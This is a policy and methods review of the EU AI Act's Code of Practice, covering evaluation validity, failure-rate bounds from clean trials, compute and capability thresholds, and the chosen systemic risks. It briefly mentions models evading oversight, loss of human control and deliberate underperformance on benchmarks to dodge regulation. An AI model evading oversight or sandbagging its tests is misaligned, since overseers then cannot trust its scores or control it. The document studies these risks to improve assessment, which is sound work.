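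"Systemic risk" is arguably still a background concept. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects that the Act treats the term as settled when researchers still dispute it, and that the Act relies on a causal link from a model's capabilities to risk without demonstrating one. The tests can still be valid without that demonstration, because a test can measure a capability well while the provider's risk model covers how the capability could lead to harm.

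### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures (the construct). Nobody can observe the construct directly, so testers can't check scores against it and have to gather several kinds of indirect evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Question | Example from AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the test cover the important parts of the construct? | A hacking test made up of short puzzles omits moving through a network |
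| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other tests of the same construct? | Two tests of refusal put the same models in nearly the same order |
| Discriminant validity | Do they differ from tests of other constructs? | A bias test fails here if its ranking mostly follows reasoning ability |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict anything outside the test? | Models with high hacking scores later turn up in more real attacks |
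| Consequential validity | What happens because people use the score? | Developers raise a refusal score by making a model reject harmless requests |
| Reliability | Does repeating the test give the same score? | A model's score moves by several points between identical runs |

A test must be reliable, but reliability alone does not make it valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time while leaving out much of what it should cover. The DeepMind experiments are careful, but they have limited content validity as evidence about harmful manipulation as the Code defines it. They study one model talking to one person in text, and do not cover the use of models to write propaganda or influence on whole populations.

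The best evidence on convergent and discriminant validity comes from Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule), grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and compared the resulting model rankings. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did.

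BBQ, a widely reported bias test, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

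Good tests of safety may agree only weakly, because "safety" may cover several separate properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) starts from a stricter condition, that a test can measure a construct only if the construct exists and causes the answers. This condition is hard to meet for loss of control, because the Code uses that term for deception, self-replication, resistance to changed goals and other things. A model could score high on one and low on the rest, so a single loss-of-control score would be hard to interpret.

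Even a sensible set of test items can give a misleading score if the scoring rule is poor. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that on R-Judge, a test of whether models recognise unsafe behaviour by AI agents, a program that always answered "unsafe" scored higher than five of the models tested.

### The Code's standard of rigour

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires signatories to conduct their model evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". The glossary divides rigour into three qualities and suggests ways of showing each, although a provider may use others:

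- **Internal validity** means that results are as accurate as science allows within the test setting and free from errors of method. Suggested proofs include large enough samples, checks of statistical significance and power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists), control of confounding variables, keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating the test under varied conditions, reading the full record of what the model did, checking that human raters agree, and measuring the model's ability to evade oversight.
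- **External validity** means that results are a good enough proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. A provider may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is.
- **Reproducibility** means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Suggested proofs include peer review, independent repetition, and giving the AI Office secure access to the data, code and methods.

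This standard applies to full assessments, and the lighter checks between them are exempt.

The glossary's suggestions for external validity are by far the weakest. A provider can follow them by stating that its simulated network had no defenders, without finding out whether that made the attack easier. The glossary also doesn't suggest comparing earlier test results with what happened after release, which would provide evidence of predictive validity. Elsewhere, the Code comes closer to this by requiring the safety margin to account for how accurate similar assessments have been.

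Test results can be hard to reproduce. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an established collection of benchmark results. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On four others the average was only 0.25, probably because only HELM's prompts contained worked examples. Only three models appeared in both sets, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that an independent team could repeat a test in good faith and get a different ranking because it worded the prompts differently.

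*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024), a working paper written partly for the people drafting the Code, proposed a standard that the Code's closely resembles. It set out four requirements for evaluations: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The Code includes the first three, in similar words, but omits portability, the ease with which different organisations can run the same test on their own equipment. The omission could matter to the AI Office, which has the power to evaluate models itself but may find a provider's tests difficult to run.

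Paskov and colleagues also explicitly treated construct validity as part of external validity. To support it, they recommended defining the risk clearly and having subject experts help design the test. The Code's definition of external validity mentions neither practice, although a separate appendix requires expertise in the evaluation team. The Code never uses the term "construct validity".

The definition of external validity is probably too narrow to fill the gap. A programming quiz might predict very well how a model answers programming questions in ordinary use. That would make it a good proxy for behaviour outside the test, but it would still be a poor measure of offensive cyber capability.

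Other parts of the Code give a firmer basis. Measure 3.2 requires methods "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A test of the wrong property is not suitable. The provider must also compare its findings with tiers defined by capability, and that comparison is meaningless if the test measured something else. So the Code very likely requires construct validity, but it does not suggest how to demonstrate it. A provider could supply everything the glossary lists without explaining why its tasks represent the capability in question. The AI Office would have a reasonable legal basis for requesting that explanation.

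### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Researchers who build benchmarks often omit this explanation too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how developers of language-model benchmarks support their claims. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model reduced them to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded what each benchmark measured, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its developers concluded.

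Nearly every benchmark had a weakness somewhere:

- **Definitions.** 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example.
- **Tasks.** Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from whatever data was easily available, and another 27% took some of them that way.
- **Statistics.** Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
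- **Justification.** 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers said it did.

Convenient data can mislead in ways that are easy to overlook. Students take the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how well it handles large numbers, where language models are weaker.

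Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, compare models statistically, analyse models' errors, and justify the benchmark's construct validity. They apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for school mathematics. They are more doubtful about using it as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Since the same score can support one claim better than another, validity depends on the claim as much as on the test.

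The review has limits as evidence about systemic risk. It covers only conference papers, so it leaves out most tests that AI companies build for themselves, and only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. One expert coded most of the papers alone, and when two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. But a later review of safety benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), found similar problems. Only 38% of the benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and 68% tested single exchanges with a model, although dangerous uses usually take many steps.

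### What 300 clean trials can show

Careful definitions do not remove the problem of small samples. Suppose a provider sends a model 300 harmful requests and the model refuses every one. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

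The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had performed a new operation on more than 30 patients and had not yet seen a complication.

A model that fails 1% of trials would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time. With a failure rate of 0.5%, it would pass them all 22% of the time, and with a rate of 0.1%, 74% of the time. Passing all 300 trials is therefore fairly good evidence against a failure rate above 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

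Multiplying the rate by the number of uses shows what this means after release. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this method. The first three rows of the table use trial counts from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, and the last row extends the same formula.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate (95%) | Failures that remain possible in ten million similar uses |
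|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| about 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the number of failures, and the real number could be zero. Whether that limit is tolerable depends on the kind of failure, since a hundred thousand rude replies would be embarrassing but ten usable plans for a biological weapon could be catastrophic. To lower the limit to one failure in ten million uses, the provider would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

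*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any limit on the number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which finding no harm cannot be informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The rate of harm depends on what the scoring rule counts as harm. A strict judge that also flags borderline answers finds more failures, so testers can study them with fewer trials, but they are then measuring a broader concept.

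*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses the shortage of trials. Its method estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, even if the behaviour did not occur in the test. It then uses the trend among the riskiest prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompts would be in a much larger set. The forecasts are sensitive to the choice of prompts, so they still need a good sample.

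The 1% bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test items seldom meet either condition. For example, the 300 requests might be 20 scenarios, each reworded 15 times. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that if the answers to all 15 versions of a scenario always match, they count as one observation. The provider then effectively has 20 trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 14%.

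Test items that do not resemble real use can bias the result in either direction. Someone trying to misuse a model keeps rewording a request until it works, so the average failure rate understates what that person can achieve. But most users never ask for anything harmful, so applying that rate to all uses overstates the number of failures. If one use in a thousand is a harmful request, ten million uses contain 10,000 of them, and a failure rate of at most 1% means at most 100 failures rather than 100,000.

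Before release, a model has no real uses to sample. Wallach and colleagues point out that replaying conversations from an older model does not solve this, because what users write depends on the answers they have just received. Testers can simulate users instead, but they need to check the simulation too. In the DeepMind study, the model used manipulative cues more often with simulated users than with real people.

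Finally, the bound covers only the failures that the testers notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that recorded no harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an AI judge misses half of a model's failures, 300 trials with no detected failures are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 2%.

### How much validation is enough

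Demanding all of this before release could stop risk assessment altogether. DeepMind needed nine experiments and more than ten thousand people to study one model and one risk. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Tests may also be out of date before anyone has finished validating them. For the worst risks, full predictive validity can't be established, because that would require comparing the scores with a series of actual catastrophes. A strict requirement could also help a provider dismiss an unwelcome result by calling the test unvalidated.

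Researchers usually treat validity as a matter of degree. Wallach and colleagues accept that nobody can say definitively when a measurement is "sufficiently valid". They ask for a higher standard when more is at stake, and for every score to come with its definition, its instrument and an account of how the testers checked it. Bean and colleagues do not expect any benchmark to satisfy their whole checklist, but they want developers to publish the checklist and explain each item they skip. Such reporting takes little effort compared with running the tests, and much of the weakness in evaluations is in reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which reviewed 52 studies of evaluation practice, found broad agreement that communication and reporting are poor.

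Benchmark developers can share some of the validation work. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers, so the developer of a new benchmark can check it against 56 others at fairly low cost. Paskov and colleagues say a rigid standard could do harm in a field that changes this quickly, which is a reason to ask providers for an explanation instead of a fixed set of proofs.

This reply is mostly right, but disclosing a test's limits does not make the test stronger. A provider that admits its test covers only part of a risk still lacks evidence about the rest, and should widen its safety margin or test further. How much this matters depends on the result. If a model breaks into a realistic network during a test, the provider has learned that the model can do so, even if the test covers little else. If the model fails, the provider can conclude that the model lacks the ability only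 if the tasks were representative, the testers brought out its full capability and the scoring caught every success. It therefore makes sense to spend most validation effort on the tests that providers rely on to call a model safe.

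## How models and risks are brought into scope

The Code requires a full assessment of a risk only if the model belongs to the top tier and the risk counts as systemic. Under the AI Act, whether a model belongs to that tier depends mostly on the amount of computation used to train it. The Code specifies some of the risks to assess and leaves the provider to choose the others.

### Why the law counts training operations

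Lawmakers wanted a test that works before a model is finished. Large training runs are so expensive that providers plan them in detail and know in advance roughly how many operations each will take. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that outsiders can check this number without seeing the model's inner workings. The number also tracks the cost of training, so the duties fall on companies with the money to meet them. Erben, Negele and colleagues think lawmakers probably set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations because it captured the most advanced models at the time.

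For a language model, a simple rule gives the approximate count:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token, two when the model makes a prediction and four when training corrects it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold. A provider can also estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their effective speed and running time. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which matters only for models close to the threshold.

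Compute is a good guide to how well a model predicts text and a fair guide to its average performance over many tasks, but according to Erben and colleagues, it does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. This is a serious weakness here because a dangerous capability can be narrow.

Developers also keep finding ways to achieve better performance with less computation. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, extra training that used about 2% of the original compute raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 45% to 68%. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which improves their answers but uses computation after training, which the threshold does not count.

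Even the amount of computation used in training can be ambiguous. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 540 times as much computation to generate each practice move as to learn from it. Leaving out the practice games would therefore omit more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would include them, because the games depended on what the model had learned so far and would have been of little use for training a different model.

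### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The drafting chairs wrote the Code for 5 to 15 providers. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, they warn that hundreds of models may exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) put the number at around 25 in 2025. The AI Office's small safety team could not examine hundreds of models in depth. The chairs asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, using measures of capability, or announcing that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

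Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶. The chairs have publicly suggested the same figure, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The higher threshold would help only for a while, because training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that rate it increases tenfold in about a year and a half. Erben and colleagues therefore also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute, and reviewing it twice a year.

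Whether the training-compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to pick out the 10 or 20 most advanced models, it has to rise as training runs grow. If it is meant to catch every model above a given level of capability, it has to fall, because better algorithms reach that level with less computation. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. But a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become harmless when a better model appears. It can safely leave the top tier only if society has developed defences in the meantime, or if the better model was the real source of the danger all along.

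The Commission can change the threshold by itself, through a delegated act. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update that September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on other criteria for systemic risk. In April 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵ and the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

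The Code reduces the burden on providers for some models above the threshold. Under Appendix 2, a provider can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm, the model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and there must be no known difference between the two that would materially increase the risk. The provider then doesn't need independent evaluators for that risk. The FAR.AI talk gives the example of a company that releases a large, a medium and a small model together and concentrates its effort on the large one.

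This is sensible, but it depends on the reference model being safe. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The provider can therefore rely on a lack of known problems instead of evidence that the older model is safe.

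### Measuring capability or reach

The Joint Research Centre commissioned studies of two other ways to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, would measure capability directly, with a set of public benchmarks. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a large and varied group of models on the same benchmarks and put the scores in a table.
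2. For each benchmark, subtract the average score and divide by the spread, so that tests with different scales count equally.
3. Use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most.
4. Calculate this sum for a new model and compare it with the score of a reference model that the regulator has chosen.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this with 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They score a model by multiplying its four results, in that order, by 2.60, 3.27, 2.30 and 1.98, adding the products and subtracting 5.25.

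Each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, had results of 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which give a score of 0.99 before the weights are rounded. Nine of the 33 models reached that level.

The method and the compute threshold can classify the same model differently. The largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with almost four times the threshold compute but scored only 0.52, so it would fall outside the tier. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83, which would put it well inside the tier, although its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. That estimate is based on the 37 billion parameters it uses for each token and the 14.8 trillion tokens it was trained on.

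The ranking of models changed little when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means the same order). But a regulator cares most about models near the threshold, where small differences in score decide whether a model is included. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have entered the tier with 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond.

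The trial also shows that running the tests improperly can distort a model's ranking. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the trial as a proof of concept with known faults.

Testing can take little work, because a provider whose model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro could stop there. Keeping the tests current takes more work. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that HumanEval had already become too easy to separate the best models, and they recommend revising the benchmarks and the reference model every six months. A provider might also make its model underperform on purpose to avoid regulation. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to deter this, since customers look at the same scores, and propose that the regulator's own result should prevail if it is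 substantially better. Their score measures general ability, so it could still miss a model that is mediocre at most things but unusually good at something dangerous.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a model's reach, defined as the number of people who interact with it directly. Every company that offers the model above a certain scale, whether or not it developed the model, would report each month how many users had sent it more than a set number of requests. The authority would then add up the reports for each model. Registered accounts are the best basis for the count, with internet addresses as a rougher substitute where nobody has to register.

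Only the companies know how many users each model has in the EU. Surveys would not work, because chatbot users seldom know which model is answering them, and downloads and search traffic are poor measures of use. A single customer who connects to a model through a programming interface may serve thousands of people, so the company that runs the final product also has to report. Because outsiders lack these figures, Röttger and colleagues do not propose exact thresholds, but they expect the relevant number of users to be in the millions.

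| Measure | Data needed | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Parameters and tokens, or chips and running time | Before training | Efficient models, and computation used after training |
| Capability score | Benchmark results for the model and for many others | Once the model can be tested | Narrow dangerous skills, and poor or deliberately weak testing |
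| Reach | Monthly user counts from every large distributor | After release | Dangerous models with few users |

The argument for counting users is that some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. A slight political bias in a chatbot hardly matters if a thousand people use it, but could shift public debate if a hundred million do. Röttger and colleagues say that such risks are "almost certainly materialising right now", although less severe than the catastrophes people fear from advanced capabilities. Their report supports this with a plausible mechanism and examples, but does not measure any effect on society.

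The Act is unclear about whether wide reach is enough for a model to present systemic risk. Under recital 111, a model can present systemic risk because of its reach, and Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and a chatbot can be biased without having such capabilities. The Code is also poorly suited to such a model. If the Commission designated a popular chatbot with mediocre capabilities, the provider would have to assess whether it could help with biological weapons, but would have to assess political bias only if it judged that risk to be systemic.

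### ESM3: a suspected hazard outside the category

These measures matter only if a model is general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a protein model that probably fails this condition. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so scientists can use it to design proteins that do not exist in nature. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the two larger versions only through an online service with safety filters.

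Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and did not test them, so the hazard has not been demonstrated. They also acknowledge that other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the real danger.

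The Act's text leaves unclear whether the protein model ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count, but Recital 99 gives models that handle text, images, audio or video as typical examples. The Commission's guidelines are much less favourable to including ESM3, because their 10²³ FLOP test also requires a model to generate language, images or video, and ESM3 does not use human language. The guidelines also exclude models built for a narrow purpose, such as playing chess or modelling the weather.

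Qureshi and colleagues say that even the smallest version passes the compute part of this test, with 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. But they describe that version as having 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, some 160 times fewer. The higher figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters.

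Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could remove the language requirement from its guidelines. If the compute requirement stayed, the largest version of ESM3, which already has safety filters, would come into scope, but the version that anyone can download and run without them would not. Their other proposals would avoid this problem. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then designate ESM3 individually, since Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output it should consider. Lawmakers could also amend the Act so that a model can be classified as presenting systemic risk without being general-purpose.

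Classification would oblige ESM3's provider to find out whether the model is dangerous, without implying that it is. The provider has no such duty under the current rules, so better evidence about the hazard may never appear. But a broad reading of "general-purpose" could bring in many scientific models with no plausible route to large-scale harm. A rule aimed at biological design tools would fit better, and Qureshi and colleagues mention the EU's export controls and planned biotechnology law as possible places for one.

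### Two tracks for identifying risks

Once a model is in the top tier, Measure 2.1 of the Code determines which risks the provider assesses. The provider includes the four specified risks, regardless of what it thinks of them, and also looks for others.

The open track begins with five types of risk taken from the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples that the provider must draw on, including risks to privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health, democratic processes, the environment and non-human welfare, as well as the concentration of power. The provider lists the risks that could come from its model and be systemic. It then analyses their nature and sources, such as the model's capabilities, tendencies and number of users.

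Three characteristics are essential to a systemic risk, and they repeat the definition in Article 3(65): a specific link to high-impact capabilities, market impact and spread across the value chain. Six more contribute to the judgement:

- **Capability-dependent:** the risk grows with the model's capabilities or first appears at the frontier.
- **Reach-dependent:** it grows with the number of people the model reaches.
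- **High velocity:** it can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- **Compounding or cascading:** it can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- **Difficult or impossible to reverse:** the damage lasts, or takes extraordinary effort to repair.
- **Asymmetric:** a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not weight the contributing characteristics or specify how many a risk must have. Neither list includes the probability or severity of harm, though a recital directs signatories to use them when the appendix's meaning is in doubt.

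A provider might consider the risk that long conversations with its model make some users' delusions worse. The risk depends on the model's reach, and the harm may be hard to reverse. It is harder to tell whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. One provider could say that it isn't, because older and weaker chatbots also flatter their users. Another could say that a model that retains months of conversation and is more persuasive creates a different risk. Settling this would require comparing the effects of weaker and stronger models on vulnerable users. The Code doesn't require that comparison at this stage, so either provider could reach its conclusion largely by argument.

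The two tracks therefore treat missing evidence differently. A provider must investigate whether its model could escape human control even if nobody knows the answer, because loss of control is a specified risk. But if nobody knows whether a model damages public mental health, the provider may decide that the risk is not systemic and stop investigating it. The precautionary recital calls for signatories to extrapolate from current trends when they identify risks, which is a reason to keep investigating, but they have considerable discretion in how they do this.

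### From six named risks to four

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, open for comment until January 2025, dropped automated AI research as a separate risk but kept large-scale illegal discrimination.

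The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) reduced the list to the present four risks. It moved discrimination, together with risks to democratic processes, to a secondary list of risks "for potential consideration". Röttger and colleagues quote the drafters as saying they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

The final text kept the four risks and turned the secondary list into the examples in Appendix 1.1. Signatories "will draw upon" these examples, which is firmer wording than the earlier "potential consideration". Automated AI research is still covered under loss of control, whose definition includes models that create or improve other AI models on their own. Part of the concern about rights is still covered under harmful manipulation, whose definition mentions democratic processes and the exploitation of people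 based on protected characteristics.

Appendix 1.4 bases the four specified systemic risks on the types, nature and sources of risk described earlier in the appendix, and on "international approaches" under Article 56 and Recital 110 of the Act. It cites no studies and does not explain why these four met the criteria and others did not.

### Disputes over the list

Carey argues that "systemic risk" in the Act stands in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models at the time and sets a compute threshold based on past models, but neither identifies which harms to prevent. A law that relies on unsettled science can also become wrong while everyone still complies with it. Carey compares the Act with EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned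 the practice of removing the large fish because it left a poorer breeding stock.

Carey's criticism fairly describes the Act, which leaves the detail to later documents. It applies less to the final Code, which his article does not discuss, because the Code describes four kinds of harm in enough detail for a provider to start testing. The criticism still applies to everything on the open track, because the three essential characteristics only restate the legal definition.

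Carey also objects that the law lets private companies decide what counts as a systemic risk. More than a thousand parties took part in drafting the Code, including the companies it would bind, and providers carry out the assessments. He expects these companies to favour risks that they can quantify and model by technical means, and cites the demotion of fundamental rights as an example.

The concern about delegation is justified for the open track, where the provider decides which risks count. But independent experts wrote the fixed list, and ease of measurement does not explain their choices well. The list includes loss of control and harmful manipulation, which are among the hardest risks to quantify, and omits discrimination, which already had widely used benchmarks, though of doubtful validity. The drafters' stated reason for the omission, that discrimination is not specific to the most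 advanced models, is a better explanation.

The strongest reply to critics who think that rights and social harms deserve a place on the list is that weak models can be biased too, so a duty that applies only to the most capable models would be a poor way to deal with bias. This reply assumes that no part of the risk is specific to the most capable models, and the Code offers no evidence for that. More capable models might discriminate in new ways, for example by inferring a person's religion or health from small clues and acting on it across thousands of decisions.

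The appeal to international practice is weaker. Recital 110 says that international approaches have drawn attention to weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control, but the same passage mentions harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy. The recital supports including the four specified risks but does not explain why the drafters left the others out.

The evidence for the four listed risks is also uneven. Röttger and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how likely or how severe catastrophic risks from frontier capabilities are. The evidence for cyber offence already includes real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, whereas the case for a lasting loss of control depends much more on laboratory tests and argument. Listing a risk only obliges a provider to investigate it, and modest evidence can justify investigating a severe harm,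 so this unevenness doesn't make the list unreasonable. But the same reasoning would support investigating a less severe harm that is much more likely. The Act defines risk by both probability and severity, so it gives no general reason to prioritise rare catastrophes over common, smaller harms.

The drafters can answer that the open track exists for these other risks. How much it achieves will depend on the AI Office. A provider could follow the whole procedure and conclude that no further risk is systemic. It would have to record its key decisions, and the AI Office could request that record. The AI Office can also influence the outcome beforehand, because Measure 2.1 requires providers to take into account relevant information that the Office or the scientific panel communicates. If the AI Office published good evidence that the most advanced models cause a kind of discrimination that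 weaker models do not, a provider would find it hard to justify leaving that risk out. This would be much quicker than redrafting the Code, but the Code does not assign anyone to produce the evidence.

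## Benchmarks and other tests run without human participants

The Code requires a provider to evaluate its model for every risk in scope. Much of this testing needs no human participants because a program can give the model questions or tasks and score the results, so the tests are inexpensive to run and easy to repeat.

### How a test produces a score

The simplest test is a question benchmark. The tester sends the model a fixed list of questions and compares each answer with an answer key. If a question has several acceptable answers, another AI model grades the answer against written criteria. The score is the percentage of answers that pass.

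A task-based test gives the model tools and a goal. In cybersecurity the usual format is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a small program and retrieve text hidden there. The score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. According to Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% in April 2026 on the hardest tasks of this kind set by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.

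A simulated environment joins many tasks together. The AI Security Institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which the model has to exploit one weak point to reach the next. The score is the number of steps completed, or the share of runs in which the model reaches the end.

A small improvement on single tasks can make a large difference over a whole chain of tasks. The range in GPT-5.5's test had 32 stages. If a model completes each stage 90% of the time and any failure ends the run, it finishes 3% of its runs (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 99% per stage, it finishes 72%. Real models can retry failed stages, so these figures are too low, but they show why results on whole attacks can rise sharply while task scores rise slowly.

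Scores also depend on where the tasks come from. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a consultancy's tests in which every model scored near the maximum on a planted flaw. On a real, unseen flaw in a large software library, all nine frontier models scored zero. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware, with success rates of 63% for easy challenges, 30% for medium, 39% for hard and zero for the top "Elite" class. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels do not reliably indicate how difficult a challenge is for a model.

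| Kind of test | What a high score shows | What the assessor still has to infer about the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | The model knows certain facts, or refuses certain requests | That it can use the knowledge in practice, or would also refuse a determined attacker |
| Task-based test | It can complete one step of an attack | That it can plan and join many steps |
| Simulated environment | It can complete a whole attack on an imitation target | That real targets are similar and that defenders would not stop it |

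None of these tests measures how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do, so the provider has to estimate both in its risk model.

### What public benchmarks cover

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed benchmarks that test for harmful behaviour instead of general ability. It found them much less mature than general tests, and unevenly developed across the Code's four specified risks. Cybersecurity had well-developed test suites, and several groups were working on tests for chemical and biological weapons.

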